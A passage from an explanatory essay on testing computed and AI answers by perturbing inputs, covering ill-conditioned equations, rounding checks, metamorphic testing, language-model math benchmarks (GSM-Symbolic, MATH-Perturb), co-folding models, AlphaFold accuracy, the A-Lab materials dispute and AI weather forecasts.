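*x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001.

The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001 have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1. If 2.0001 changes to 2.0002, subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001*y* = 0.0002, so the solution becomes *x* = 0, *y* = 2. A change of 0.005% in one number moves both unknowns by 1. Both answers are exactly right, though a user who sees a program jump from (1, 1) to (0, 2) might suspect a fault. A program that gave (1, 1) both times would be wrong on the second problem.

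On a graph, each equation is a straight line and the solution is the point where the lines cross. These two lines are almost parallel, so shifting one slightly moves the crossing point a long way.

The *condition number* measures this instability as the largest factor by which a small relative change in the data can be magnified in the exact answer. For linear equations with a table of coefficients *A*, it equals ‖*A*‖ × ‖*A*⁻¹‖, where *A*⁻¹ is the table that turns the right-hand sides into the solution, and ‖ ‖ can stand for the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Here the rows of *A* are (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), and the rows of *A*⁻¹ are (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000). The condition number is 2.0001 × 20,001, or about 40,000. The change from 2.0001 to 2.0002 was magnified about 20,000 times, half the worst case.

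A high condition number is a property of the problem, so no solver can remove it. If the figures on the right-hand side came from an instrument accurate to 0.01%, even a perfect program could not produce a useful solution from them. Questions in words can also be sensitive to small changes. Changing a person's age from 17 to 18 reverses the correct answer to many legal questions, so a sudden change in a machine's answer is not enough to show that the machine made an error.

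### Changing the rounding instead of the data

A method can be unstable even if the problem is not. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after most steps. William Kahan, the mathematician who led the design of the arithmetic standard that most processors follow, recommended a simple check, which is to run the same program on the same data with different rounding settings. The standard lets a user round to the nearest value, always down or always up. The true answer stays the same, so if the results differ widely, rounding has spoiled at least some of them.

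Suppose a program keeps four significant digits and has to calculate √1001 − √1000, which is 0.015807. It can subtract the roots directly or use the equivalent formula 1/(√1001 + √1000).

| Rounding | √1001 − √1000 | 1/(√1001 + √1000) |
|---|---|---|
| To nearest | 0.02 | 0.01581 |
| Always down | 0.01 | 0.01581 |
| Always up | 0.01 | 0.01581 |

This problem is stable, since replacing 1000 and 1001 with 1010 and 1011 changes the exact answer by only about half a percent. The computed answer is inaccurate because subtracting two nearly equal rounded numbers leaves mostly rounding error. Rounding down and rounding up both give 0.01, which is more than a third too low, so agreement between rounding settings doesn't prove that a result is accurate.

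### Checking known relations between outputs

Software engineers often have to test programs when nobody knows the correct output. In 1998 T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy a relation that must hold between correct outputs. Someone testing a route planner may not know the shortest route across a city, but if every street is two-way, the shortest route from A to B must be the same length as the shortest route from B to A. Closing a street can't make the shortest route shorter, and a route from A to B through C can't be shorter than the shortest route from A to B.

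If the relation is correct, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. The method misses errors that don't violate the relation. If the planner's map leaves out a bridge, its routes will be equally long in both directions, and closing a street will never shorten them. The planner could pass all three tests and still send drivers on a long detour. Testing the closure of the missing bridge might expose the error, because no route would change, which would look odd to a tester who knows that the bridge is busy.

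### Running one program on equivalent inputs

Knight and a colleague, Paul Ammann, used small changes to the input to work around faults as well as to find them. Unlike N-version programming, their method, data diversity, runs one program on several inputs that should lead to the same output. They tested it on programs from the 1986 missile-defence experiment and reported the results in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987).

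How well the method works depends on the size of the region of inputs in which a program fails. Ammann and Knight mapped parts of two such regions by varying two of the input numbers and keeping the others fixed. The program failed at every point they tried inside these regions. One region was about 40 billion times as large as the other, so a small change would nearly always move an input out of the smaller region but would often leave it inside the larger one.

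To produce an equivalent input, they moved every radar point a short distance in a random direction. The coordinates ranged from −40 to 40, and the distance was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Real radar is not perfectly accurate, so they considered the new points an equally good description of the same scene. If the program failed, the system would rerun it on a changed input, up to three times. The table shows the share of failures that would remain for seven known faults.

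| Fault | Moved 0.01, one retry | Moved 0.01, three retries | Moved 0.1, one retry | Moved 0.1, three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 98% | 94% | 87% | 75% |
| 7.1 | 59% | 29% | 26% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 90% | 74% | 39% | 7% |
| Four others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Additional retries help less than one might expect, for the same reason that additional versions do in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The chance *Q* that a changed input also causes a failure varies from one original input to another, so the share of failures that remain after *n* retries is the average of *Q*ⁿ. For fault 6.2, one retry at the largest distance leaves 87% of failures. If *Q* were the same for every input, three retries would leave 0.87³, or 66%. They actually leave 75%, because some inputs lie so deep inside the failure region that nearly every retry also fails.

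These figures assume a perfect acceptance test, one that detects every wrong output and triggers a retry. Real systems rarely have one. Without it, a user could run the program on the original input and a changed one and compare the outputs. The one-retry columns give the largest share of failures that this comparison could miss. It would miss none caused by four of the faults, but for fault 6.2 it could miss up to 98% if the points moved by 0.01 and 87% if they moved by 0.1.

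The comparison can also raise false alarms. If a condition requires two points to be within 5 units of each other, and they are 4.99 apart, moving them may change the right answer. Ammann and Knight mention rotating the whole scene as a safer option for problems in which only the points' relative positions matter. Rotation changes every coordinate but leaves all the distances the same.

### Arithmetic problems with new names and numbers

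Language models can give the right answer to a test question because their training text contained it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this by turning 100 of GSM8K's arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program filled in each template in 50 ways, which produced 50 versions of the 100-question test. The steps needed to solve each question stayed the same.

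The researchers also added clauses to the questions. Some affected the answer, such as another price change in a question about the cost of a phone call. In a question with a clause that did not affect the answer, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

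The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Changing only the names in the questions usually left scores close to the original. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, especially for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models' training data included the original questions, and that the models were matching patterns learned in training rather than reasoning.

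The evidence for this from new names and numbers is weak. The researchers pointed out that scores varied from one version of the test to another. Gemma2-9B's scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. But if a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, chance alone would give its scores on 100-question tests a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 × 100), or about 4 points. Still, the scores would not have varied at all if, for each question, the model could solve either every version or none, so some of its answers did depend on details that should not have mattered.

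*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, also questioned the drop in average scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the new ones, although another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions because they think a solver that understands a question should get every version of it right, so its answers should not resemble coin tosses. That is a reasonable standard for an ideal solver, but people also make slips, and the researchers did not test people for comparison.

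### Are the changed questions harder?

New numbers can make a problem harder even if the method stays the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the range of numbers slightly to get enough versions, so more answers had three digits. To see whether this mattered, they checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's written solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, this would lower the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. Harder arithmetic could therefore explain about 2 of the 8 percentage points the model lost.

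Difficulty explains the effect of irrelevant clauses much less well. Adding two relevant clauses makes a question longer and usually adds steps to the solution, yet GPT-4o scored 88% with two relevant clauses and only 63% with an irrelevant one. o1-preview scored 94% and 77%. Both models could handle a more complicated problem, but they often used information they should have ignored.

Some of the changed questions are arguably ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer key includes the donated items in the comparison, but o1-preview and o1-mini left them out. A person might do the same, because writers don't usually mention an irrelevant plan when asking a question. Other errors are harder to excuse. When a question gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last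 year, o1-preview used last year's prices to calculate what a customer should pay now.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a control for difficulty. It takes 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of American high school competition questions, and adds two variants of each, written by graduate students. The simple variant can be solved by the same method as the original. In the hard variant, a small change to the text makes the original method fail. Each variant has a different answer from the original.

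| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

On the simple variants, o1-mini did equally well even though the answers had changed, so it had not just memorized them. Its lower score on the hard variants is more difficult to interpret, because these problems require more advanced methods. A solver that reasoned well but knew less mathematics would also do worse on them.

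To separate the two explanations, the researchers read the models' wrong solutions. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting at a round table, and the probability that the three are sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are chosen in order, and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 2 = 20 ways to do this out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, so the answer is 1/36. In one solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. A lack of mathematical knowledge doesn't explain that mistake well, because the model solved the variant in half of 20 attempts.

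The researchers judged that o1-mini had applied something it remembered from the original problem to the changed one in 40% of its errors. If that is right, such mistakes account for about half of its fall in accuracy. But the figure is based on only 20 solutions, so the true share of such errors could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

A user could look for such errors without an answer key. The original and its variant always have different answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong at least once. This check would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss many errors. On the hard variants, answers that matched the original key made up less than 10% of most models' errors, though the share was higher for three of the most accurate models.

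Huang and colleagues also gave each model the original problem with its solution before asking it to solve a variant. This helped nearly all models with the simple variants. On the hard ones, it corrected many errors but introduced others, because models followed the example where it no longer applied. For most models, the net gain was less than five percentage points. Showing a model a solved example may therefore make it less sensitive to how the new case differs.

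### Irrelevant sentences with and without numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* left open whether any extra text causes models to make errors or only extra numbers do. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tested the two separately. For example, in a problem about the profit from renovating a house, they inserted one of two sentences that don't affect the profit, either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint". They tested 13 models on GSM8K, and four of those on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

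Adding one irrelevant sentence without numbers to a problem made little difference to most models. Adding one with numbers lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, from 94.1% to 84.5%. Adding twice as many irrelevant sentences as the problem originally contained lowered it to 67.3%. The difference between the effects of sentences with and without numbers is good evidence that the numbers, rather than the interruption, caused most of the errors.

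Larger models did much better. On GSM8K, adding one sentence with numbers lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4% to 95.7%, and the largest addition lowered it to 93.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.2% to 95.2% and then 94.1%. Although these losses are small, o3's error rate more than doubled. Some of the additional errors may not be the models' fault, because the researchers took the sentences with numbers at random from other GSM8K problems. A stray sentence about someone buying three more apples could change the meaning of a question about apples.

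Sun and colleagues also removed the final sentence of each GSM8K problem, which usually contains the question. The models still gave the answer in the key 20% to 40% of the time. The researchers consider this a sign of memorized problems or pattern matching. It might be, but the missing question can sometimes be guessed. A person who reads that Josh bought a house for $80,000, spent $50,000 on repairs and increased its value by 150% could guess that the question is about his profit. A model that states this guess and then answers it has not made an error. A better test would remove a fact that nobody could guess, such as the price of the house. Any model that still gave the right profit would almost certainly have seen the problem before.

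### What the tests imply for newer models

The strongest models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores should not be used to judge current ones. Even within the experiments, better models were less affected by changes that should not matter. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck dismisses earlier Apple results on AI reasoning, blaming a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. OpenAI sells those models, and Bubeck did not present a new test, though he agreed that revisiting the results would be interesting.

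Independent evidence suggests that models of that generation answer more consistently than earlier ones, but that this consistency is not a good reason to trust their answers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated, reworded and translated finance questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each usually kept its answer, even when the answer was wrong. As models improve, changing a question in ways that should not matter will probably expose fewer of their errors, because fewer will depend on wording.

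Models may still be less stable on problems outside mathematics. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) reviewed research on questions about other people's beliefs, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. Models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard versions, but small changes still lead to errors. The survey also describes models that contradict their own moral judgements when researchers reword a question slightly. This check needs more care than one in arithmetic, because rewording a moral question can change what it implies.

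### Altered binding sites

Scientists have used the same approach to test whether AI models follow the laws of physics. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called the binding site. A molecule that binds there is a ligand. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of them: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

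Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each with a side chain that gives it a particular size and charge. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged side chains help hold it in place. The researchers replaced 11 amino acids around the binding site in three ways. To check that ATP should no longer bind, they simulated the forces between the atoms.

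| Binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Predictions by the four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All put ATP in the site |
| Side chains removed | 42% | All put ATP in the site, in much the same position |
| Filled with bulky side chains | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the site; two moved it but kept it nearby |
| Side chains replaced with dissimilar ones | 0% | All kept ATP in the site |

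The result for the removed side chains is weak evidence against the models, because ATP still touches the protein's backbone and has plenty of room, and the simulation suggests that it would often stay. The other two alterations are much stronger evidence. Several predictions had atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapping, which is physically impossible.

The same thing happened with MEK1, a protein that was not in any of the models' training data. Three models kept placing its ligand in nearly the same position after every alteration. The researchers then altered the binding sites in 285 other protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

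The models were free to put the ligand elsewhere on the protein, although they had to put it somewhere even if it wouldn't bind at all. They also give a confidence score that could have served as a warning, but it did not help much. Among AlphaFold3's predictions with a score above 80 out of 100, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after an alteration, compared with 78% when the site was intact.

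Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most co-folding models search for similar sequences and known structures, and use them alongside the protein's own amino acid sequence. Changing 11 amino acids in a long chain hardly affects the search results, so much of the model's input stays the same. A user who sees only the final prediction would not know how little the input had changed.

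The researchers also altered ligands. They added methyl groups, which are small chemical groups, to glucose one at a time to weaken its binding to another protein. After the first group, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket, while the other three models hardly moved it. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's reaction as the expected one, but in their simulation the chance that glucose was bound fell only from 91% to 81% after one group, and then to 6% after two. The three models that kept the glucose in place were therefore probably right about the first change, and Chai-1 was too sensitive to it.

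The reference here is itself a computer simulation. It gave ATP only a 61% chance of being bound to unaltered CDK2, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. A fall to zero in a pocket full of bulky side chains is easier to believe, because they leave little room for the ligand. Laboratory tests of the altered proteins would settle whether ATP still binds.

### Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

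For unaltered CDK2, AlphaFold3 put ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its measured position, a fraction of the width of an atom. Comparison with observation, or with Chai-1 or Boltz-1, which put ATP in the same place, would have confirmed the prediction. Only a change to the problem could show that the prediction did not depend on the forces that hold the molecule there. If a conclusion depends on a fact, changing the fact enough to make the conclusion false should also change the conclusion. A machine that repeats its old conclusion either did not use the fact or used it wrongly, even if its original answer was correct.

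Researchers can apply the same test to the steps a language model writes before its answer. If the answer depends on those steps, changing them should affect the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in several models' mathematical reasoning had almost no effect on the answers. Removing half of them barely lowered the models' scores. In another study, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. The group also found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer.

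These findings show that a model's written steps are a poor record of how it reached its answer. The answer may not have been a guess, though, because the model could have done the necessary work without writing it down. A step can also be sound but unnecessary. If a pupil does a sum and then checks it by another method, crossing out the check won't change the result.

Unsound reasoning matters less if people can verify each answer, as they can with a formal proof. Bubeck argues that it is more productive to ask what models can do than to explain away their successes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people want right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust the models in cases they can't verify. For example, it doesn't matter to a chemist who only wants the position of ATP in natural CDK2 if AlphaFold3 recognized the protein, but a chemist designing a new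 binding site needs a model that responds correctly when the site changes.

A solver that reasons soundly can still fail a changed question by misreading a sentence or slipping on a larger number. Repeating the original question shows how often the model makes such mistakes anyway, and the researcher can then look for a pattern in the errors beyond that rate. If a model is asked for a total number of kiwis and subtracts the ones described as small, the error is more revealing than an occasional wrong sum, because it shows which part of the question the model misused.

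Passing such a test is even weaker evidence, because a model can learn to pass. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added relevant clause. Its score on new problems of that kind rose slightly, but its score on problems with two added clauses fell. Someone who tested it only on problems with one added clause would have concluded that its reasoning had improved.

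A faulty method can also happen to give the right answer to every variant a tester tries. A pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits will get the right answer for 16/64, and also for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who happened to choose those last three as variants would find no mistake. To expose the faulty method, the teacher has to choose a fraction for which striking out digits gives the wrong answer. This is easy for a teacher who suspects what the pupil is doing, but otherwise it depends on luck and on how many fractions the teacher tries.

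## AI conclusions checked against measurements and answer keys

To learn how often an AI model's conclusions are right, a researcher must compare them with something that did not come from a similar model. This can be a measurement, as for the shape of a protein, the contents of a powder or tomorrow's temperature, or an answer key, as is usual for a mathematics problem. As models improve, errors in the reference account for a larger share of the models' apparent errors.

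### How scientists measure the shape of a protein

Most known protein structures come from X-ray crystallography. A crystallographer grows a crystal, in which a huge number of copies of the protein line up in a regular pattern, and sends X-rays through it. The protein's electrons scatter the rays, which a detector records as spots. A computer turns the spots into an electron-density map, which shows where the electrons are concentrated. The crystallographer then builds a model of the atoms that fits the map and deposits it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

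Even the map involves some interpretation. The detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, which is the position of the wave's crests relative to those of the other rays. Calculating the map requires both, so crystallographers often take approximate phases from a model of a similar protein and improve them step by step. A wrong starting model can leave traces in the map.

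Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instead uses radio signals from a dissolved protein to find distances and angles between its atoms, and a computer searches for shapes that fit them. It usually finds several, so an archive entry based on NMR contains a set of similar shapes.

The two methods have different weaknesses. In a crystal, neighbouring molecules press on each other and may bend a loose part of the protein. A dissolved protein can move freely, but NMR mostly measures distances between atoms that are close together, so small errors can add up along the chain. If both methods give the same shape, the crystal probably did not distort it. Mitchell trusts NMR partly because of such agreement. NMR is especially useful for checking AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acids, because AlphaFold was trained mostly on crystal structures and could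 have learned their distortions.

In a 2020 prediction contest, AlphaFold did worst on proteins whose reference structures came from NMR. Either the predictions or the references were at fault. To find out which, Nicholas Fowler and Mike Williamson used NMR data in 2022 to estimate how flexible each part of a protein was, then checked which structure, AlphaFold's or the NMR one, would be flexible in the same places. They found that one of the contest's NMR structures was poor. AlphaFold's predictions for other proteins also tended to be more accurate than the NMR structures, except for some very mobile proteins, for which AlphaFold had given low confidence scores.

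### AlphaFold against density maps

If a prediction differs from a model in the archive, the crystallographer may have misplaced some atoms where the map was unclear. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, therefore compared predictions directly with the maps. They chose 102 structures deposited by other scientists between December 2021 and May 2022, and recalculated the maps from the X-ray data without using the deposited models. They used AlphaFold predictions to get the first phases, so any remaining bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

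The deposited models still fitted the maps much better than the predictions did. Their average correlation with the maps was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Proteins bend, so even two good measurements of the same protein differ. To estimate how much, the researchers used 926 pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein was packed in different ways. They compared the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The median difference was 0.6 ångströms between two crystal structures and 1.0 between a prediction and the deposited model. Much of AlphaFold's extra error was a gradual distortion across the whole molecule. When the researchers smoothly stretched one structure to follow the other, both medians fell to 0.4.

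AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the carbon atoms were from their measured positions.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Difference between two crystal structures | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score is a useful guide, but one in ten of the positions with very high confidence was off by more than 2 ångströms, which is more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Two crystal structures of the same protein differ by that much at one position in 20, so the protein's flexibility might explain up to half of these cases.

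Side chains, which often determine what a protein binds to, were also less accurate than in a second crystal structure. Among amino acids with scores of at least 70, 20% had a side chain in a clearly different position from the deposited model, and 7% were incompatible with the map. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. In one case, there were almost no electrons where AlphaFold had put the side chain. The map's density averaged 0.1 units at the predicted atoms and 2.8 at the deposited ones, with an uncertainty of 0.8.

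These errors were about as common in the parts biologists care about most. The original publications on the 102 structures named 733 amino acids, usually because of their function. Of these, 53 (again 7%) had side chains that the map ruled out.

The sample favoured AlphaFold in one respect, because 86% of the sampled amino acids had scores above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins as a whole. But Terwilliger and colleagues point out that AlphaFold had no information about other molecules bound to the protein, so it could not have predicted their effects.

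Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 take bound molecules into account. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested several of them on about 2,600 measured protein–ligand structures published too late to be in the models' training data. The models did well when the training data included a similar protein binding a similar molecule, and much worse when it did not. This fits with the finding that AlphaFold3 often failed to respond to altered binding sites. An average over recently published structures can hide the weakness, because many new structures closely resemble old ones.

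### A robot laboratory's new materials

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them and measure the results with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and calculations suggested that all were stable or nearly stable.

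The claim depended on automatically reading X-ray patterns. X-rays passing through a powder produce a row of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights also depend on which elements sit where. For each target, the researchers trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds made from the same elements, with 200 variations of each. To identify a sample, they ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of certain connections switched off, and accepted the most common answer. The confidence score was the share of runs that gave this answer. This score has the same limitation as a language model's self-consistency, because all 100 versions of the network had learned from the same simulated patterns.

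A second program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern to match the measured one as closely as possible. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained this program on eight patterns from a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Training rewarded it for reducing the mismatch, but a small mismatch does not show that the target is in the sample, because a different compound might match just as well.

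### The critics' re-analysis

In March 2024 a group of chemists at Princeton and University College London concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 compounds that the A-Lab team claimed, including two made with human help. They looked most closely at the 36 that supposedly made up more than half of their samples, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

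- In 18, the calculated pattern was a very poor fit and often missed strong peaks.
- In 8, the researchers had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 24, there was no evidence that the elements were arranged as predicted, and a known compound with a different arrangement could explain the pattern.
- In 3, the identification was right, but the compound was already known.

The most common problem comes from the way databases describe crystals. A calculated structure gives each element its own positions, but in many real compounds two elements share a set of positions at random, which chemists call disorder. A predicted ordered compound may contain the same elements in the same proportions as a known disordered one and have almost the same X-ray pattern.

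Chemists can sometimes tell an ordered compound from a random mixture, as they could with one target, Mg₃NiO₄. If magnesium and nickel were in separate positions, as predicted, the diffraction pattern would have an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern has none. The spacing of the atoms also fits a random mixture. The basic unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's product it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The robots had therefore mixed the right ingredients in the right proportions, but the product was a long-known type of mixture.

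Another target was an ordered compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Its X-ray pattern is practically identical to that of the known, disordered version, so no refinement of the X-ray data could have shown that the A-Lab had made the new one. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases chemists should assume they have made the known compound until another technique shows otherwise.

The critics' own fits were not definitive. The critics did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, which made the data less precise. This loss of precision matters little for a missing peak but more for small differences in peak height.

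### The correction

The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) refined all the X-ray patterns again by hand and published a reply, *Author Correction*, in *Nature* in 2026. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and declared four inconclusive, because known compounds could explain the patterns equally well. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

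The two sides' counts are still far apart, mainly because the two sides count different things. In the corrected paper, a synthesis succeeds if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Mg₃NiO₄ would meet that standard, though a chemist who wanted the predicted material would consider it a failure. The corrected paper also states that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. Even if true, this shows only that the robots can make a compound with roughly the intended structure and composition, which gives little support to the original headline about discovery.

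The authors did the second analysis themselves, although independent reviewers checked it, and they used the same X-ray measurements as in the first. A stronger check would use a method prone to different errors, such as electron microscopy, which can show the composition of single grains in a mixed powder.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri criticized GNoME, Google DeepMind's much larger collection of predicted crystals, because they found little evidence that its entries were new, credible and useful. Their criticism did not concern the A-Lab, and *Nature*'s correction does not settle it.

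### How often do predicted materials form?

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to predictions from three databases, including the Materials Project. The physics and materials group in Florida melted together the elements of each of 34 predicted compounds. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

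Only three of the 34 met that standard. Three others formed a predicted structure, but two were already known and the third was a variant of a known compound. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and 11 separated into several other materials. The remaining seven formed a different structure or one the researchers could not identify.

The Florida group made mostly metallic compounds by a different method, so its work does not repeat the A-Lab's experiment. A compound that did not form after melting might also form under other conditions. But the results confirm that disorder is a common reason for predictions to fail. Much of the disorder was predictable. An existing model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone gave more than 50% for nine of the ten disordered products, and at most 20% for each of the six compounds that formed as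 predicted.

The group also found errors in the records it had used to decide which compounds were new. After making its products, it found that three had already been reported. One of the three, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was in the main database of known crystal structures, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical", so a laboratory that relied on that label would have wrongly announced it as new.

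Di Gianluca and colleagues summarize other tests with very different results. In one, 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, and in another, none of 15 did. The successful group had searched one family of compounds that chemists understand well. A single success rate for all AI or computer predictions of materials would therefore mean little.

### Weather forecasts and the choice of reference

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It combines old observations with short forecasts from a physical model, which calculates the weather from the laws of motion and heat. The result is a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, in squares about 30 km wide.

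A reanalysis is convenient because it has a value for every place and hour, but it is partly the output of a weather model. An AI model trained to reproduce it will also learn its systematic errors, and testing the AI model on later years of the same reanalysis will not reveal them.

Suppose ERA5 is 2°C too cold in a mountain valley because the valley is too narrow to show up on its grid. An AI model trained on ERA5 will forecast temperatures 2.5°C too low there, and a physical model will forecast temperatures 1°C too low.

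| Reference | AI model's error | Physical model's error |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.5°C | 1°C |
| Thermometer in the valley | 2.5°C | 1°C |

AI weather models beat physical models when scored against the ERA5 reanalysis but lose when scored against thermometer readings. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the European Centre's physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its developers scored GraphCast against ERA5 and the physical model against the Centre's own estimate of the weather. This is fair in that neither forecast is penalized for differing from the other's reference, but it hides the systematic errors that each forecast shares with its own reference.

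Comparisons with weather stations have not overturned the main result. John Bjørnar Bremnes and colleagues compared forecasts with measurements at 183 Norwegian stations in 2023. The AI model Pangu-Weather was slightly better than the European Centre's physical model for temperature and slightly worse for wind. A regional physical model with a 2.5 km grid clearly beat both. Calibrating the forecasts against earlier station readings improved them all, especially those with coarse grids. Calibration would help in this way if much of the error was systematic, as it was in the valley.

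A thermometer is also an imperfect reference, because it measures the air at one spot while a forecast gives an average for a whole grid square. The two can differ even if both are right. The thermometer is the better reference for a farmer who wants to know about frost in one field, but the reanalysis may be better for a scientist studying large weather patterns.

The choice of reference data matters most for storms. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the narrow ring of strongest winds in a hurricane, so a model trained only on ERA5 tends to forecast winds that are too weak. Andrew Charlton-Perez and colleagues found a similar weakness in four AI models' forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit western Europe in November 2023. The models predicted the storm's position and general shape well but underestimated its peak winds.

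In 2025 Google DeepMind released a hurricane model trained on a reanalysis and on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. Those records draw on measurements from aircraft, ships and satellites. In a preliminary analysis of that year's Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that the model's five-day position forecasts were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physical model. This is strong evidence because the observations did not depend on either model and did not exist when the forecasts were made. But it comes from one season with 13 named storms, not all of which lasted five days.

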